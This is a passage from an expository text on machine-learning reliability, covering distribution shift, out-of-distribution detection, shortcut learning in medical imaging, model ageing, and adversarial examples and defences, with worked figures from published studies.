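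Suppose that one strong feature, which is always +1 or −1, points to the correct class 95% of the time. There are also 10,000 weak features, each of which leans towards the correct class by 0.03, with random variation that has a standard deviation of 1. Each weak feature is almost useless alone, but their average points to the correct class 99.9% of the time. An attacker who can move every feature by up to 0.06 can make all the weak features lean the wrong way, but can't change the sign of the strong one. A model that averages the weak features is therefore almost always right without the attack and almost always wrong with it, while a model that uses only the strong feature is right 95% of the time in both cases.

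No way of combining the features avoids the problem. The strong feature disagrees with the weak ones in about 5% of ordinary cases, and a model with 99% accuracy must follow the weak features in at least four-fifths of those cases. The attacker can make the other 95% of cases look exactly like these. The model then classifies at most a fifth of the altered cases correctly, so its accuracy under attack is at most 19%.

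Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020) reply in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness* that accuracy and robustness need not conflict on real images. In the standard image datasets they examined, images from different classes were much further apart than the usual attacks could move them. If images from different classes are always at least 2r apart, then an image altered by less than r is still closer to its own class than to any other. A rule that picks the nearest class would therefore be perfectly accurate and perfectly robust to such alterations. On this view, the loss of accuracy comes from current training methods.

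Both theorems are correct, so the dispute is about which assumptions fit real data. The measured distances are weaker evidence than they seem. If we drew 100,000 cases from the artificial task above, any two would almost certainly differ by more than 4 in at least one feature. The sample would look very well separated compared with an attack of 0.06, even though no model can be both highly accurate and robust on that task. A better argument for Yang and colleagues is that people easily recognise slightly altered photographs, so a rule that is both accurate and robust seems to exist for everyday objects. This argument is weaker in medicine, where a model may pick up faint signs of disease that no doctor can see. Better training may not remove the trade-off there, so developers should report accuracy both with and without attack.

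### Moving to a new hospital

A new hospital may change every input by far more than a certified radius. Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2009), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, prove a limit on the error that a model can make after such a move. Let S be the old hospital and T the new one, and let H be the set of models from which the developer chose, such as all possible settings of one network. For a task with two possible answers, every model in H satisfies, with high probability,

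error in T ≤ error in S + d/2 + sampling term + λ.

The distance between the hospitals, d, depends on the models in H. It is twice the largest difference, over all pairs of these models, between how often the two disagree in S and how often they disagree in T. Measuring d requires patients' records from both hospitals but no diagnoses. In practice, developers can estimate a distance of this kind by training a classifier to tell which hospital a record came from. If the classifier's average error is e, the estimate is 2(1 − 2e), which is 0 if the classifier can only guess and 2 if it is always right.

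The last term, λ, is the lowest sum of errors on S and T that any single model in H could achieve. If no model works well in both hospitals, training in the old one is unlikely to produce a good model for the new one.

Suppose the model's error in the old hospital is 4%, the classifier that guesses the hospital is wrong 40% of the time, and λ is 3%. Then d is 0.4, and the bound is 4 + 20 + 3 = 27%. The sampling term comes on top. If m is the number of records from each hospital, v is the VC dimension (a measure of how flexible the models in H are) and δ is the accepted chance that the bound fails, the term is

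4 × √((2v × ln(2m) + ln(2/δ)) / m).

For v = 100 and δ = 0.05, the term adds another 22 percentage points with a million records from each hospital. With 10,000 records it exceeds 100 points, so the bound is consistent with any error rate. Large neural networks usually have a VC dimension far above 100. The theorem is therefore more useful for identifying what can go wrong in a new hospital than for calculating a figure for a safety case.

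Even the 27% relies on knowing λ, which nobody can measure without diagnoses from the new hospital. X-rays from the two hospitals could look exactly alike, so that d is 0, while 10% of them show a faint shadow that only the new hospital's doctors count as disease. Any model has to give each of these images one answer, which will be wrong in one of the hospitals, so λ is at least 10%. If the doctors agreed, λ could be close to 0, but the images would be the same, so comparing them can't show which case is true.

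Ben-David and colleagues assume that λ is small, which is reasonable for many tasks but excludes serious concept shift. Drift tests that compare only inputs can't detect such a shift either. The new hospital has good reason to collect diagnoses if a classifier can easily tell the two hospitals' inputs apart, but a classifier's failure to do so doesn't show that the model is safe.

Once the diagnoses are available, the hospital hardly needs the bound. With 200 diagnosed patients and an observed error of 10%, it can estimate the true error to within about four percentage points. It can also train on the new cases. Ben-David and colleagues analyse training that gives a weight w to errors in the new domain and 1 − w to errors in the old one. This weighted error differs from the error in the new domain by at most (1 − w)(d/2 + λ). A high weight therefore reduces the harm from outdated data, but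 it also makes the model depend on a small sample. The best weight depends on the distance d and on how much data is available from each domain.

### How much testing is enough?

Suppose a system fails with probability p in each trial and the trials are independent. The chance of n trials without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives the highest failure rate that is still compatible with a clean record at 95% confidence:

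(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ 3/n.

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is almost exactly −3. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommends the rule to surgeons who have not yet seen a particular complication, as long as n is above 30. The rule is just as useful for checking a correction. If a repaired triage model handles 300 new cases without a dangerous mistake, its true rate of such mistakes could still be 1%. One mistake in the 300 would raise the limit to about 1.6%.

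*Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report by Kalra and Paddock for the research organisation RAND, applied this reasoning to driverless cars. American roads had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles in 2013, so driverless cars would have to drive about 275 million miles without a death to show that their rate was no higher. Since a real fleet will eventually have failures, Kalra and Paddock also calculated how far the fleet would have to drive to measure its failure rate, or to show that it was better than human drivers.

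| Miles needed, at 95% confidence | Deaths | Reported injuries | Reported crashes |
|---|---|---|---|
| To show a rate no higher than the human one, with no failures | 275 million | 3.9 million | 1.6 million |
| To estimate the rate to within 20% | 8.8 billion | 125 million | 51 million |
| To show a rate 20% below the human one (80% power) | 11 billion | 161 million | 65 million |

A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 mph would need 12.5 years to drive the 275 million miles and about 500 years to drive the 11 billion. Kalra and Paddock concluded that developers could not establish safety by test driving alone and would also need methods such as simulation, and that some uncertainty would remain even then.

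Fleets have grown since then. CleanTechnica's *Why Autonomous Vehicles Need Billions of Miles* (2025) put Waymo's total at 96 million miles with passengers. At the 2013 human rate, we would expect about one death in that distance, with a 35% chance of none, so even zero deaths would prove little about the death rate. We would also expect about 74 reported injuries, enough for a useful comparison if the roads and reporting rules were similar.

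The 3/n rule assumes that future miles resemble those already driven. Suppose a fleet completes the 275 million miles without a death, and 1% of those miles were in construction zones. The result is compatible with up to 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles overall. In the worst case, all of that risk lies in construction zones, where the death rate would be 100 times the overall rate. If the fleet then moves to a city where 10% of miles are in construction zones, its overall rate could be ten times the apparent limit. If the new city has snow and the old one had none, the record provides no limit on the death rate in snow.

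The miles also have to be independent. A thousand trips down the same quiet street reveal less than a thousand trips down different streets, and cars that run the same software tend to have the same weaknesses.

A software update causes another problem, because the record belongs to the old version. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) holds that tests can support a reliability claim only for the version of the software they used. It says that reusing data from older versions is probably infeasible for machine-learning components, because nobody can explain the models well enough. Applied strictly, this rule would reset the count to zero after every update, even one that fixes a known danger.

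Engineers can reduce the mileage if they have other good reasons to trust the car. Zhao, Robu and colleagues (2019), in *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing*, use a cautious form of Bayesian inference, which combines road tests with confidence gained beforehand. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020) extends the approach to updates. In its example, earlier evidence has reduced the requirement for the old version from 275 million to 69 million miles without a death, and the fleet has driven them. The further distance then depends on how confident the assessors are that the new version is at least as safe:

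- If they are certain, it needs no further miles.
- If they are 99% confident, it needs about 19 million miles without a death.
- If they are 80% confident, it needs about 170 million.

The last figure is more than the old version originally needed, even though the assessors think the update is probably an improvement, because the method is pessimistic by design about the remaining 20%. For a company that updates its cars often, evidence that an update did no harm can matter more than the miles already driven. One way to get that evidence is to run both versions on the same recorded or simulated situations, though this too covers only those situations.

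### Recognising unfamiliar inputs

No test record covers conditions that never arose, so a system would ideally detect when conditions are unfamiliar, as AESIA expects of high-risk systems. For this task, called *out-of-distribution detection*, a developer trains a detector only on familiar inputs, and it must then distinguish them from unfamiliar ones. In *Is Out-of-Distribution Detection Learnable?* (2022), Fang, Li and colleagues examined when this is possible. They call the task learnable if, given enough familiar examples, some training method can get arbitrarily close to the lowest achievable error, whatever the unfamiliar inputs turn out to be.

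Without further assumptions, detecting unfamiliar inputs is not learnable, partly because they can overlap with familiar ones. Suppose every patient has either a familiar disease or a new one that looks identical on X-rays, and let q be the share with the new disease. A detector that calls all the images familiar is wrong for a share q of patients, and one that calls them all unfamiliar is wrong for a share 1 − q. The better choice depends on whether q is above one half, and familiar images contain no information about that.

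Fang and colleagues prove that detecting unfamiliar inputs can remain unlearnable even when they never overlap with familiar ones. A finite set of examples always leaves gaps, and unfamiliar inputs might lie in any of them. Without overlap, standard fully connected networks can learn detection only if the number of possible inputs is finite. Digital images meet this condition, but there are so many possible images that the result offers little practical reassurance.

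Changing how we score the detector does not help much either. Many researchers avoid choosing an alarm threshold by measuring how often a detector ranks a random familiar input above a random unfamiliar one. *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection* (Fang, Li and colleagues, 2024) proves similar impossibility results for this measure and concludes that we should not expect any one method to work everywhere.

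The positive results depend on how unfamiliar the inputs are. Fang and colleagues show that detection is learnable, under suitable conditions, when a minimum distance separates familiar inputs from unfamiliar ones. A standard example is telling photographs of animals and vehicles from handwritten digits. They warn that detection may not be learnable when the inputs have similar content or style, as with two collections of small photographs that show different objects.

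*A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection* (Garov and Chaudhuri, 2025) considers a weaker goal, in which the detector must eventually succeed but nobody can set a limit in advance on how many examples it will need. The paper proves that even this goal can be impossible when familiar and unfamiliar inputs never overlap, which disproves a conjecture by Fang and colleagues. The goal is achievable if the two kinds of input are separated by a minimum distance, or if they don't overlap and at least one kind is spread smoothly enough. If the familiar inputs also lie within a region of known size, developers can set the number of examples beforehand.

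Garov and Chaudhuri suggest that existing detectors may do well on benchmarks because the benchmark data happen to have such convenient properties. A hospital can't assume that its own data share them. A detector trained on chest X-rays may reliably reject a photograph of a hand but still accept images from a new scanner, which look much more like its training images. Before relying on a detector, the hospital would have to test it on the kinds of unfamiliar input the hospital expects to receive.

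## Experiments on distribution shift

Theory gives only a loose limit on how badly a model will do in a new hospital or city, so researchers train a model on one set of data, test it on another and measure the difference in performance.

### History: new tests for old models

For almost ten years, developers of image classifiers had competed on the same ImageNet test photographs. For *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019), Recht, Roelofs and colleagues built a second test set of 10,000 images by repeating the original procedure as closely as they could. They took photographs from the same website, uploaded in about the same years, and paid online workers to pick out those that showed the right object. Published models scored 11 to 14 percentage points lower on the new set, with the best falling from 83% to 72%. On a similar remake of CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs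 in ten categories, the losses ranged from 3 to 15 points.

Recht and colleagues found that each extra percentage point of accuracy on the old ImageNet test came with about 1.1 points on the new one. For CIFAR-10, the figure was 1.7. If models had scored lower on the new images because researchers had spent years tuning them to the old ones, the newest models should have gained least on the new images. The researchers concluded instead that the new images were probably slightly harder.

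A follow-up experiment showed that small differences between test sets can matter. For each candidate image, the team recorded the share of workers who had selected it as an example of its category. When they built a test set from the images selected most often, with an average share of 93%, models scored 2 points higher than on the original test. The set that produced the large losses had an average share of 73%, almost the same as the original's 71%. That match may be less close than it looks, because as few as ten workers judged each image. Some hard images will have got a high share by luck, and a pool with many hard candidates would contain more of these.

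The remade tests used the same source of images, but *WILDS* (Koh, Sagawa and colleagues, 2020) assembles ten datasets in which the hospital, camera, region or user changes, as it would in practice. Six of them show the range.

| Task | What changes | Score without the shift | Score with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finding tumours in tissue images | Hospital | 93% | 70% |
| Identifying animals in photographs | Camera location | 47 | 31 |
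| Finding wheat heads in photographs | Region and time | 63% | 50% |
| Classifying land use from satellites | Later years, worst region | 49% | 32% |
| Detecting toxic comments | All comments, then the worst-off demographic group | 92% | 56% |
| Completing computer code | Software project | 75% | 68% |

The animal scores are an average over species of a measure that combines missed animals and false identifications. The others are accuracies.

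Accuracy may fall partly because the new data are harder for any model. Wheat, for instance, grows more densely in some regions, which makes the heads harder to tell apart. Koh and colleagues therefore trained a second model on a mixture that included images from the new regions, and tested both models on the same photographs. The second model scored 63%, 14 points higher than the first, so that gap comes from the training data. Koh and colleagues could not make this comparison for every dataset. The two tissue scores, for example, come from different images, so harder slides could account for part of that gap.

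The ten gaps also can't show how often a shift does harm, because Koh and colleagues kept only datasets with a large drop in performance. They left out several real shifts that caused little or no drop, including a change of location in object recognition for driving.

### When better models stay better

The remade tests hardly changed the ranking of the models. In *Accuracy on the Line*, Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021) checked whether this holds more widely, using more than 3,000 trained models. They plotted each model's accuracy on familiar data against its accuracy on shifted data, after converting both with Φ⁻¹, the function that appears in the formula for certified radii. For many shifts, the points lay almost exactly on a line. R², the share of the variation that the line accounts for, was 0.996 for 219 models on the remade ImageNet test and 0.984 for 162 models on satellite images.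 Models that differed in type, amount of training data or length of training fell at different points on the same line.

Recht and colleagues offer a simple illustration of how such lines can arise. Suppose each model has a skill, s, and each image a difficulty, and that the model is right with probability Φ(s − difficulty). If the difficulties follow a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ, the model's accuracy is

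Φ((s − μ) / √(σ² + 1)).

Suppose σ is 1 in both test sets and the new images are harder by 0.5 on average. A model that scores 90% on the old images scores 82% on the new ones, while a model that scores 70% falls to 57%. The better model loses fewer points even though the images became harder by the same amount for both. A smaller drop is therefore weak evidence that a developer has done anything specifically to improve robustness.

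Miller and colleagues also found shifts in which accuracy on familiar data and accuracy on new data did not follow a clear line. Among models with 95% accuracy on tissue images from familiar hospitals, accuracy at a new hospital ranged from about 50%, no better than guessing, to 95%. When the researchers added random noise to CIFAR-10 images, the linear fit had an R² of only 0.44. With noise that had the same statistical pattern as the images, R² rose to 0.93.

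*Accuracy on the wrong line* (Sanyal, Hu and colleagues, 2024) shows that noisy data combined with irrelevant features can be enough to make the models that score best on familiar data score worst on shifted data. Choosing the model that scores better on familiar data is still a reasonable default, but a hospital needs some results from its own patients before it can rely on that rule.

### Shortcut learning

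A model learns a shortcut when it relies on a cue that goes with the right answer in the training data but not elsewhere, as grass went with cows in the earlier example. Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, looked for shortcuts using 158,323 chest X-rays from three American hospital systems. Pneumonia appeared in 34% of the images from Mount Sinai in New York, but in only 1.2% of those from the National Institutes of Health (NIH) and 1.0% of those from a network in Indiana.

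The researchers trained a neural network on images from Mount Sinai and the NIH. They measured its AUC, the probability that it ranks a random patient with pneumonia above a random patient without it. An AUC of 0.5 is equivalent to guessing, and 1 is perfect. The network scored 0.931 on new patients from the same two institutions and 0.815 on patients in Indiana.

The network's AUC was only 0.805 among Mount Sinai patients alone and 0.733 among NIH patients alone, so its lower score in Indiana does not show that it diagnosed pneumonia less well there. The pooled score of 0.931 was higher because the network could also gain by telling the two systems apart. Ranking every Mount Sinai patient above every NIH patient would by itself give an AUC of 0.861. A second network, trained to identify the hospital system, was right for more than 99.9% of the images from these two. One of its cues was a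 metal token that technicians place in the corner of the image. Much of the pooled score therefore did not reflect an ability to diagnose pneumonia, and testing more patients from the same two systems would not have revealed this.

Zech and colleagues then tested the explanation directly. They drew five groups of 20,000 patients, half from each system, with pneumonia in 5% of each group. The groups differed only in how the pneumonia cases were split between the two systems.

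| Pneumonia at Mount Sinai | Pneumonia at the NIH | AUC, same two systems | AUC, Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9.9% | 0.1% | 0.899 | 0.641 |
| 9% | 1% | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 5% | 5% | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 1% | 9% | 0.807 | 0.703 |
| 0.1% | 9.9% | 0.849 | 0.683 |

The balanced group had the lowest score in the usual kind of test and the highest in Indiana. Because the researchers controlled the split, this is better evidence of a shortcut than the first comparison. But the Indiana scores are imprecise because only 39 X-rays there showed pneumonia. The 95% interval for the score of 0.641 is 0.552 to 0.730.

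Early in the pandemic, many developers took X-rays of COVID-19 patients from one source and X-rays of everyone else from another. Any difference between the sources then predicted the disease perfectly, so models could use it as a shortcut. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, reproduced this approach with 408 COVID-19 images, collected from publications and websites, and 112,120 NIH images without the disease. The resulting models lost half of their predictive performance on X-rays from hospitals in the Valencia region of Spain. Simpler models did no better.Limiting the COVID-19 cases to those in which a radiologist had seen signs of the disease did not close the gap either, so concept shift is an unlikely explanation.

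To find out what the models were using, DeGrave and colleagues swapped the small markers that show left and right between an X-ray of a patient with COVID-19 and one of a patient without it. The swap multiplied the model's odds of COVID-19 by about a million for the patient without the disease and divided them by almost 300 for the patient with it. Swapping the markers had a significantly larger effect than swapping 1,000 random patches of the same size. The experiment used only one pair of images, so it shows that the model could use the markers but not how often it did.

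Some shortcuts also work in other hospitals. For example, the models could detect a patient's position in the image, which differed between ill and healthy patients in both datasets. A model that relies on position may pass external validation and still fail where staff position patients differently. DeGrave and colleagues therefore want developers to examine which parts of an image a model uses, as well as test the model at other hospitals.

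Developers can also look for shortcuts in a dataset before they train a system on it. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* describes models that each test for one kind of cue. In its experiments, image sharpness and contrast predicted the diagnosis in COVIDx, a public dataset from computer scientists, but not in three datasets curated by medical professionals. This method can rule out only the cues that developers test for.

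### Underspecification

Shortcuts such as the hospital's identity improve a model's test score, but models can also differ in ways that have little effect on the score. In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) call a training procedure underspecified when it could return many models that score about equally on familiar data. Training returns one of these models more or less by chance, which matters if they handle a shift differently.

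The researchers trained 50 copies of ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, on the same ImageNet data. The copies differed only in their random seed, the number that determines chance choices such as the network's starting values. All the copies scored close to 75.9% on ordinary test images, with a standard deviation of 0.1 points. On heavily pixelated versions of the images they averaged 19.7%, with a standard deviation of 2.4 points, more than 20 times as large. Two standard deviations either side of that average spans about 15% to 25%. A copy's score on ordinary images did not reliably predict its score on pixelated ones.

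This is compatible with Miller and colleagues' finding that ordinary accuracy predicts shifted accuracy, because they fitted their lines to models whose ordinary accuracy varied widely. The 50 copies have nearly the same ordinary accuracy, so a line of this kind gives nearly the same prediction for all of them.

D'Amour and colleagues also found this effect in a medical model. They trained ten versions of a network that detects diabetic eye disease in photographs of the retina, again changing only the random starting values in the final stage of training. The versions' AUCs varied more on a type of camera absent from the training data than on the standard test. Two versions had almost the same calibration on each of the four familiar camera types but clearly different calibration on the fifth. A clinic with the new camera could therefore get sensible probabilities from one version and misleading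 ones from the other, and the developer's standard test would not reveal the difference.

A similar experiment with ten skin-disease models was less conclusive. Accuracy varied more than expected by chance for one skin type, but the variation for three others was consistent with sampling noise.

Underspecification is another reason not to assume that test results for one version of a model hold for the next, even if both have the same score. If a hospital will use the model with several scanners, the developer has to test every new version on all of them.

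### Models that age

Data can change over time even in the same place. In *Temporal quality degradation in AI models*, Vela, Sharp and colleagues (2022) measured how prediction errors grow as a model ages. They used 32 datasets on the weather in Basel, delays at hospital clinics, flight delays at American airports and share prices. They applied four common methods to each dataset: a linear model, two methods that combine many decision trees, and a neural network.

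For each of the 128 pairs of dataset and method, the researchers ran 20,000 simulations. In each one, they picked a random date, trained the model on the year of data before it, and tested the model on data from a random number of days later. They divided the model's average squared error on the later data by its error at the time of training, so a ratio of 2 means the error has doubled.

Vela and colleagues report that performance degraded over time in 91% of the pairs. Some models got worse gradually, while others worked well for a long time before their errors rose sharply. In some cases the typical error barely changed but the worst errors grew, a problem that monitoring only the average could miss. Two methods could also behave differently on the same data. On one dataset, the neural network began to fail after about a year, while the linear model stayed accurate.

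The 91% is not the share of deployed systems that will fail, for several reasons:

- Vela and colleagues chose the datasets, and did not sample them from systems in use. Fifteen of the 32 concern flight delays at airports and 11 concern share prices, so the pairs are also far from independent.
- Nobody retrained the models as they aged, which many organisations would do.
- The paper states no minimum increase in error that counts as degradation. A small increase might not matter to any user.
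- The models forecast quantities such as temperature and delay. The result may not carry over to a network that reads X-rays.

The true share could be lower or higher. The researchers excluded data with abrupt changes, and a real system may well meet one.

They also argue that the causes of ageing lie in the models and not in the data, since errors grew even where the data looked stable. This goes too far, because a model that nobody retrains always gives the same answer to the same input, so its expected error can rise only if the inputs, the outcomes or the relation between them changes. A chart of daily flight delays can look steady while the reasons for the delays change, which would be a concept shift. The experiment does establish that some methods tolerate such changes much better than others, and that a model's errors can grow even when a chart of the data looks steady.

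The cause of a decline in performance is harder to isolate outside a simulation. *Assessment of a deep learning model for COVID-19 classification on chest radiographs* reports that a model's AUC fell from 0.76 to 0.67 on a larger and more recent set of X-rays. Differences in time period, patient age, vaccination and severity of illness may all have contributed.

### Broader data and special training methods

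The most direct remedy is to train the model on data from the conditions in which it will be used. Koh and colleagues obtained the higher scores for wheat and satellite images this way, keeping the test images the same.

More data can also make matters worse. When Zech and colleagues combined data from two hospital systems with very different rates of pneumonia, the network trained on the larger dataset learned to recognise the hospital. Developers who pool data therefore need to check whether the source predicts the answer, and balance the groups if it does.

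Often nobody has data from the new conditions, and researchers have developed special training methods for this case. Ordinary training minimises the average loss over all examples, which failures in a small group barely affect. *Group distributionally robust optimisation*, or group DRO, instead divides the examples into groups and minimises

the largest, over all groups g, of the average loss in g.

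The method can fail with large networks, which can memorise the few examples in a small group. The training loss is then close to zero in every group, but the model still does badly on new examples from that small group. *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* (2019) shows that developers can reduce this gap with enough regularisation, meaning techniques that stop a model from fitting its training examples too closely.

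Koh and colleagues tried group DRO on all ten of their datasets. It raised accuracy on toxic comments about the worst-off demographic group from 56% to 70%, still far below the 92% average. On tissue images from a new hospital, its accuracy was 68%, against 70% with ordinary training. Group DRO could give more weight to comments about the worst-off group because they were in the training data, but it could not do the same for a hospital that was absent. Two other methods, which push a model to treat all training sources alike, did not help with the tissue images either.

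In *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization*, Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz (2020) ran a larger comparison of nine training methods, including ordinary training. They used seven collections of images, each divided into domains such as photographs, cartoons and sketches. They hid one domain at a time, trained on the others and tested on the hidden one. They tried 20 random choices of settings for each method and repeated the whole study three times, training 45,900 networks in total. Ordinary training did as well as the best methods.

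On four of the collections, it also beat the best published results by 0.8 to 2.0 points. This comparison is less fair, because Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz used a larger network than most earlier researchers had. The first comparison is more informative, because they tested all the methods under the same conditions.

Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz suspect that some earlier successes came from the choice of settings. A researcher who picks the settings that work best on the hidden domain has used information that nobody would have before deployment. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz therefore regard a method as incomplete unless it includes a rule for choosing its settings.

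### Retraining only the last layer

A remedy that takes less computation depends on what a network has learned besides the shortcut. Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022) studied this in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, using Waterbirds, an artificial dataset in which a model has to tell waterbirds from landbirds. In 95% of the 4,795 training images, waterbirds appear against water and landbirds against land.

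A network trained on these images was right only 73.8% of the time on the combination of bird and background it handled worst. When the researchers replaced the backgrounds with plain grey, the same network's score rose to 93.7%. A second network, trained without any mismatched backgrounds, scored 38.4% on the original test and 94% on grey. Both networks had evidently learned to recognise the birds but gave too much weight to the background.

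The earlier layers of an image classifier turn the image into a list of numbers called features, and the last layer multiplies each feature by a weight and adds up the results. Kirichenko and colleagues leave the earlier layers alone and fit new last-layer weights on a small set of images in which every combination of bird type and background is equally common. The background doesn't predict the answer in this set, so its features lose most of their weight. On standard tests, the method matched or beat others that need much more computation, and it took only minutes on one GPU even for large ImageNet models.

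Retraining the last layer works only if somebody knows what the shortcut is and can collect a balanced dataset, and if the network has already learned the right features. In an artificial test where a simple digit predicted the answer perfectly and the intended cue was a much harder picture of a car or truck, the intended cue could not be recovered from the features with equal accuracy. Le, Schlötterer and Seifert (2023), in *Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?*, tried the method on medical data and found that it can improve accuracy for the worst-off group but leaves the model susceptible to shortcuts.

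### Larger models with broader training

Developers now often start from a model already trained on a very large and varied dataset instead of correcting a narrow one. D'Amour and colleagues compared ResNet-50 with Big Transfer, a larger network that Google researchers had first trained on about 300 million images.

| Test | ResNet-50 | Big Transfer |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary ImageNet photographs | 76% | 86% |
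| Heavily pixelated photographs | 20% | 56% |
| Photographs with very low contrast | 9% | 46% |
| ObjectNet: familiar objects in varied settings | 26% | 52% |

The gains under distribution shift are much larger than the gain on ordinary photographs. Big Transfer differs from ResNet-50 in both size and training data, so we can't tell from this comparison which of the two caused the gains. The larger model was still underspecified. Across 30 copies, the standard deviation in accuracy was 0.1 points on ordinary photographs and 1.9 points on low-contrast ones.

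The benefit of broad training depends on the task. Miller and colleagues found that models first trained on ImageNet were more accurate on both familiar and shifted data. On satellite images, the line relating these two accuracies was the same as for other models, so their accuracy after the shift was no higher than their accuracy on familiar data would predict. On animal photographs from new cameras, they followed a different line. One conjecture is that ImageNet's many viewpoints help with new camera angles on the ground but not with satellite images, which are always taken from directly above. For tissue images, training on ImageNet first did not make accuracy at a new hospital any more predictable.

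Miller and colleagues also tested two versions of CLIP, an early vision-language model that classifies pictures by comparing them with written descriptions. Without training on CIFAR-10, CLIP did slightly better on a remade CIFAR-10 test than expected from its score on the original. These scores date from 2020 and 2021, and today's models are far more capable.

Developers of pathology AI now build on foundation models trained on millions of tissue slides. But in the perspective *High Time for Pathology AI*, Yousef, Attia and colleagues (November 2026) still call for independent tests across institutions and scanners, separate results for subgroups of patients, and a trial in each laboratory. They accept that developers can reduce differences in appearance by standardising the colours of stained tissue or varying them during training. These methods do not help if the training slides lack rare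 diseases or if two hospitals label the same tissue differently.

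## Experiments on adversarial perturbation

An attacker looks for the change to an input that does the most damage, and that change can be too small for a person to notice. Researchers call the altered input an adversarial example. In the experiments on distribution shift, by contrast, nobody chose the new hospital or camera to cause errors.

### Why small changes work

Suppose a simple classifier multiplies each number in an image by a weight, adds up the results and answers "cat" if the total is positive. A CIFAR-10 photograph has 32 × 32 pixels with three colour values each, or 3,072 numbers. Let the numbers run from 0 to 1, and let each weight be +0.01 or −0.01. If random noise moves every number up or down by 8/255, about 3% of the full range, the effects mostly cancel and the total typically changes by about 0.017. An attacker who knows the weights can move every number by the same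 amount in the direction that lowers the total, which then falls by 0.96, about 55 times the typical change from random noise.

For very small changes to an image, a neural network often behaves like a weighted sum, with the gradient acting as the weights. The gradient gives the rate at which the network's loss rises as each number in the image increases, and anyone with a copy of the network can calculate it.

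Researchers disagree about why networks are sensitive to adversarial perturbation. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues, 2019) attributes this sensitivity to patterns in the data that predict the answer but are brittle and mean nothing to people. The weak features in Tsipras and colleagues' artificial task are an example. As *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) recounts, Ilyas and colleagues built training sets that contained only brittle patterns, and models trained on them still classified images well. Models trained in the ordinary way on only the sturdier patterns became fairly robust.

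*Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) replies that some adversarial examples do not use such brittle patterns and are blind spots of one particular trained network. The difference matters when the attacker has no access to the target network. Two networks trained on similar data may learn the same brittle patterns, so an image that fools one can fool the other, but a blind spot in one may not exist in the other.

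### Training against the worst case

Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, made the attacker part of the training objective. Let θ be the network's weights, L the loss, and S the set of allowed changes, such as moving each colour value by at most 8/255. Training should find

the θ that minimises the average, over cases (x, y), of max L(θ, x + δ, y), taken over all δ in S.

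This is the worst-case error defined earlier, except that L is a smooth measure of error instead of a count of right and wrong answers. Adversarial training alternates between the two parts of the formula:

1. The inner step looks for the worst change. It starts at a random point within the allowed range and repeatedly replaces x with P(x + α × sign(gradient)). This moves every number by a small amount α in the direction that raises the loss, and P pulls back any number that has gone past the limit.
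2. The outer step adjusts θ as in ordinary training, but it uses the altered images with their correct labels.

The inner step may miss the worst change. To see how much this mattered, Mądry and colleagues ran the search from 100,000 random starting points around each of several images. The final losses for each image were close together, with no outliers. This is good evidence that similar searches would not do much better, though it does not rule out a rare, isolated point with a far higher loss.

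On CIFAR-10, an ordinarily trained network classified 95.2% of unaltered images correctly. The adversarially trained version scored 87.3% on unaltered images and 45.8% under the strongest attack the researchers tried. Network size also mattered, because a boundary that keeps a box of altered images around each original on the correct side has to be more complicated than one that separates only the originals. Very small networks trained against a strong attack gave the same answer to every image.

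The protection is specific to the changes in S. On a set of handwritten digits, accuracy dropped sharply soon after the changes exceeded the size used in training.

### Defences that did not last

Researchers have proposed many other defences, such as cleaning an image before the network classifies it. In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) examined nine defences from a leading machine-learning conference that were supposed to withstand an attacker with full access to the network. Seven of them made the gradient useless for finding adversarial examples, sometimes unintentionally. The examples still existed, but the usual search could not find them. With better searches, they defeated six of the seven defences completely and one partly. Without additional adversarial training, the accuracy of the four that used CIFAR-10 fell to 9% or less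 under attack. Mądry and colleagues' method, one of the two that left the gradient usable, kept 47%.

Athalye and colleagues also list signs that a test has failed to find adversarial examples that exist:

- A search that takes one step succeeds more often than one that takes many.
- Attackers without access to the network do better than attackers with it.
- Some attacks fail even when the attacker may change the image without limit, and so could replace it entirely.

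These failures changed how researchers tested new defences. In 2017 almost nobody used *adaptive* attacks, which are designed for the particular defence under test, but by 2020 nearly everyone did. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) then defeated all 13 recently published defences they tested. Most were no better under attack than an undefended network. The original teams had often reused an attack that had beaten an earlier defence, without working out how to change it for their own.

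Tramèr and colleagues picked the 13 defences to illustrate different ideas, so the result does not estimate what share of all defences would fail. They did report every defence they picked, and the developers of 12 of them acknowledged that the attacks worked. For a buyer, a developer's own adaptive test is weak evidence, because the people who designed the defence also decided how hard to attack it.

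### A common test

Tramèr and colleagues argue that nobody can automate adaptive attacks, which makes them slow and hard to compare. RobustBench, a public ranking of defended image classifiers, instead runs the same set of four attacks, called AutoAttack, on every model. It limits the kinds of model that may enter, to keep out defences that only make the gradient useless. Because developers might tune their models to AutoAttack, it also invites outsiders to submit adaptive attacks.

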